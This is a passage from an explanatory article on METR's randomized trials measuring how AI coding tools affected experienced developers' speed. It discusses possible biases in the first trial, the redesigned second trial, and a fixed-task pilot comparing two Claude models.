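max(0, $50 × (1 − (true ratio − guess)²))

About a third of them could earn up to $100 instead. With a true ratio of 0.84, a guess of 0.9 earns almost the full $50 and a guess of 1.6 earns about $21. A guess of 2, which means AI halves the time, earns nothing.

Becker and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this rule. Experts would normally do best by reporting the average of what they believe, but because the payment can't fall below zero, they can sometimes do better by ignoring less likely outcomes. An expert who thinks there is a 60% chance that the ratio is 1 and a 40% chance that it is 3 would earn an expected $11 by guessing the average, 1.8, and $30 by guessing 1. METR chose the rule because it was simple. The floor only matters to people who think they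 could be off by more than 1, and it seems unlikely to explain why both groups of experts were so far off.

The evidence that developers overestimated the benefit of AI is statistically stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The measured effect is 2.2 standard errors from zero but about five from the 20% saving that developers reported afterwards, if their answers are taken as exact. METR (2025) considered putting "Developers Overestimate Speedup" in the title of its main graph for this reason, and because it expected the overestimate to hold in more settings than the 19% slowdown would. Recht also considered over-optimism about AI one of the main lessons. METR still put the slowdown in the title because it was confident in its measurements and worried that playing down a surprising result would mislead people if its own view of AI turned out to be too optimistic.

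## What could bias the result, and what happened when METR repeated the trial

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five: developers were over-optimistic about AI, they knew the code very well, the repositories were large and complex, AI output was unreliable, and the models lacked the unwritten knowledge that maintainers rely on. For example, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated, and one developer spent at least an hour on a failed attempt before starting again by hand.

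All five factors could slow developers down outside the trial too. Other explanations, which are harder to rule out, would make the slowdown an artifact of the experiment.

### Overuse and inexperience

Developers knew when they could use AI and that METR was studying it. Several said that being in the trial sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive. In the exit survey, developers described their use as normal, as experimenting, or as using as much AI as possible. Becker and colleagues report the results inconsistently, with a larger slowdown among the experimenters and heavy users in one place and no clear effect in another. With so few developers in each group, the survey can't rule out that overuse made the slowdown worse.

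The results don't support the other common suspicion, that developers were slow because they lacked experience with Cursor. Only 44% had used it before the trial, but they were slowed down about as much as the others. The slowdown also stayed about the same when METR left out up to the first eight AI-allowed issues each developer worked on, though it should have shrunk with practice if developers were still learning. An unfamiliar editor doesn't explain the result either, because developers who used similar editors in both conditions were slowed down by 24%.

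Issues done by someone with more than 50 hours of Cursor use showed a speedup of about 25%, which seemed to suggest that experience helps, but they all came from one developer. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. This developer was slower with AI, and including their issues moves the estimate for the over-50-hours group to roughly zero. METR left its original graph unchanged to treat every developer's answers the same way.

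Two people are too few to show whether long practice helps. Even a real speedup among heavy users would be ambiguous, since they may have become worse at working without AI.

The maintainer of jsdom, a JavaScript imitation of a web browser, had little experience with coding agents before the trial but doubts that this explains much of the result. The agent was easy to learn, but it kept failing to follow the project's conventions for tests, even with many examples in neighbouring folders. On another issue, Google's Gemini kept adding a constant that did not exist in the web standard it was supposed to follow. The maintainer enjoyed getting the agent to do repetitive work, which felt like a game, but did not think this was faster.

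Developers may have accepted some loss of speed because AI made the work easier. After the trial, 69% of them continued to use Cursor.

### Order of work, scope and pay

Developers chose the order in which they did their issues after learning which ones allowed AI. METR had said in its recruitment notice that it would slightly randomize the order, but it dropped that plan. A developer who did the AI-disallowed issues when rested and the AI-allowed ones when tired would make AI look slower. No developer reported doing this, but METR could not see their whole workflow and does not rule it out.

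Differences in scope could bias the result more seriously. A description such as "improve the tests" doesn't specify how much work to do, and a developer with AI might do more. METR compared the amount of code with the developers' forecasts of how long each issue would take without AI. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour on AI-allowed issues. At that rate, if a developer without AI wrote 200 lines for an issue with a two-hour forecast, a developer with AI would write 294 for a similar one.

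Chance alone would produce a difference in lines of code at least this large about one time in six (p = 0.16). The extra lines may also be wordier code or automatically generated files. But if the AI-allowed issues contained just 19% more useful work, developers would have got as much done per hour with AI as without it.

In METR's survey, developers who thought AI had expanded the scope of their issues were slowed down less than those who did not. If expanded scope explained the slowdown, they should have been slowed down more. Their opinions are weak evidence, however, because developers badly misjudged their own speed. One developer did say that without AI they would not have put so much effort into the project's Python tooling.

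Hourly pay gave developers no financial reason to hurry, but METR expected it to have little effect on behaviour. Working slowly would not bias the comparison if developers did it equally whether or not AI was allowed, but waiting for a model gives them an extra chance to get distracted. One participant said that in ordinary work they often looked at social media while a prompt ran and stayed there long after it had finished. They were more careful during the trial, and their pay went to their employer anyway. The jsdom maintainer found that the screen recording discouraged distractions in both conditions.

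### Issues that developers never finished

Developers had promised to complete every issue, but three left a total of seven AI-disallowed issues unfinished, and four left a total of six AI-allowed ones. If the unfinished AI-disallowed issues were unusually hard, leaving them out would make work without AI look faster than it was.

METR checked whether dropout caused the slowdown by leaving out developers with unfinished issues. The slowdown was 42% among developers who finished all their AI-disallowed issues, and 21% both among those who finished all their AI-allowed issues and among those who finished everything. These results don't suggest that dropout caused the slowdown, but removing just three developers raised the estimate to 42%, which shows how much it depends on a few people.

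The regression estimates from the main analysis give a rough idea of how much damage the seven missing issues could do. To cancel the slowdown entirely, they would have to raise the average logarithm of completion time across 117 AI-disallowed issues by 0.174. Each of the seven would therefore need to be longer by

0.174 × 117 / 7 ≈ 2.9

on the log scale, which means taking about 18 times as long as a typical AI-disallowed issue with the same forecast. That is hard to believe. It would take much less to make the result statistically insignificant: if the seven had each taken about 40% longer than expected, the lower end of the confidence interval would reach zero.

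Developers also dropped 24 issues on purpose. Eleven were too hard, five were no longer relevant, and someone else had completed three. In the worst case, all 24 were AI-disallowed, and they and the other seven would cancel the slowdown if they had taken just 2.2 times as long as expected. This is very unlikely, since developers said their reasons for dropping the issues had nothing to do with AI, and METR reviewed the issues and agreed. Still, these 24 leave a bigger gap in the evidence than the 13 that developers failed to finish.

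### Work that never entered the draw

Randomization can only balance the issues that developers submit. One participant, who works on a discussion website's code, held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. They also left out large, open-ended projects because these were harder to describe as neat issues. AI might have helped more with those projects. Another developer told METR that their issues were ordinary work "but sampled from the small end".

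A small share of missing tasks could change the average. Suppose AI halved the time needed for the withheld tasks and made the submitted ones take 19% longer. If developers had withheld one task in five, the average effect across all tasks, on METR's logarithmic scale, would be about zero. There is no evidence that developers withheld this many tasks in early 2025, but METR did not measure how many they withheld.

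The trial may also have put off programmers who relied heavily on AI, because they would have to work without it on half of their issues. Nobody raised this concern during recruitment, but after the trial one developer said they would probably not join another for that reason.

Participants interpreted the result differently. The jsdom maintainer wondered whether the random assignment of issues had been unlucky. A performance problem forecast to take 30 minutes took over four hours with AI, and test writing forecast to take an hour took even longer. But some forecasts for AI-disallowed issues were badly wrong too, and the maintainer decided to trust the average over many issues.

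The website developer found it plausible that AI had slowed them down in February 2025, but much harder to believe that it still did by that summer, because the models had improved so much. METR's estimate for this developer alone ranged from taking three times as long with AI to saving 40% of the time, which is too wide a range to show whether AI slowed them down or sped them up.

### The second trial

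METR began a second trial in August 2025, using the latest tools. In February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues) reported that the second trial's data were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping developers by then.

The repeat trial used the same basic procedure but was much bigger, with 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. It also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

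| Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates from the second trial point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. If the +19% and −18% estimates are independent and their intervals are 95% intervals, the change between them is about 2.3 standard errors, which chance would not often produce. But the −18% figure leaves out six of the original developers, and the tools, tasks and pay had all changed.

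The smaller gain among new developers is slightly surprising. If familiar code and large, mature repositories partly caused the original slowdown, AI should have helped more on newer and smaller projects. The intervals overlap so much that the difference may be noise. It may also reflect who was willing to take part and which tasks they submitted.

### Why METR distrusted the new numbers

By late 2025, more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and fewer were willing to work without AI. METR (2026) found it harder to recruit and keep developers, and the lower pay probably made this worse. One developer from the first trial wanted to help but hesitated, saying, "I really like using AI!" The developers who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing from the repeat trial.

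Among developers who did join, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

An invented example shows how this can even reverse a result. A developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI adds 12 minutes to eight of them but cuts the other two to half an hour each. All ten would take 20 hours by hand and 18.6 with AI, a saving of 7%. The developer is unwilling to do the last two by hand and submits only the other eight. Those take 16 hours by hand and 17.6 with AI, so even a perfectly run trial would find a 10% slowdown.

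Asking for task descriptions before the draw doesn't solve this, because developers still know that a draw is coming.

Some developers were also less likely to finish AI-disallowed tasks, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the longest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Others said the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed with and without AI, so the times being compared were not always for equivalent work.

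Agents also made the time records less reliable. Suppose an agent works on a bug for 40 minutes while the developer spends 35 of them on something else. The bug took five minutes of the developer's undivided attention, but during the other 35 the developer may also have been thinking about it, checking on the agent or recovering from interruptions. Depending on how developers count that time, AI could look better or worse than it was.

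METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real speedup because some developers and tasks are missing from the data. It thinks AI likely helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR bases its view partly on interviews with developers, and the first trial showed that developers' impressions of speed can be unreliable.

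### New designs and the fixed-task pilot

In February 2026, METR listed six possible ways forward. One is to run a shorter, more intensive version of the experiment, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer developers refuse tasks or drop out. Another is to randomize by developer instead of by task.

Three of the options don't require an experiment on human developers. METR could improve its questionnaires and combine them with studies of how people spend their time, or continue to test what agents can do alone. It could also study records of AI use, such as the roughly 4% of GitHub commits that Claude Code was writing at the time. In an analysis of this kind in METR's *Notes* from the same month, Amy Deng used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to look for an upper bound on the productivity gain. Such records are plentiful, and nobody has to give up AI to produce them.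 But they contain no comparison group, so researchers must estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

The sixth option is to give everyone the same task. METR piloted a version of this in November 2026 and described it in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which is a program that gives an existing AI model further training.

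People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight hours, a speedup of about 1.8 times. The pilot compares the time needed to reach the same result, which is easier to interpret than the time spent on issues whose scope can vary.

This design addresses the main problem with the second trial. Nobody has to work without AI, so AI enthusiasts have less reason to refuse, and participants can't withhold the tasks on which AI would help most. But randomizing people brings back the risk of uneven groups.

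The pilot is also much less realistic than the original trial, because participants no longer work on their own projects or choose their tasks. A model that is very good at speeding up one script may be less useful for fixing a compiler or designing an experiment.

People also change what they work on when they have AI, which a trial with fixed tasks can't measure. METR (2026) distinguishes old tasks, which people would do without AI, from new tasks, which they do once they have it. It expects the gain in the value of people's work to be at least the productivity gain on old tasks and at most the gain on new tasks. For example, a developer with AI might start building prototypes in an hour that would have taken two days by hand. Timing only the bug fixes the developer used to do would miss this benefit, but counting each prototype as two days saved would exaggerate it, because without AI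 the developer would not have thought most of them worth building.

The pilot's main limitation is that it compares Fable 5 only with Opus 4.6, so it does not measure the effect of using AI compared with working by hand. Its result would be 1.8 whether Opus 4.6 had made this task take 20% longer than working by hand or half as long. Fable 5 would be 1.5 times as fast as working by hand in the first case and 3.6 times as fast in the second.
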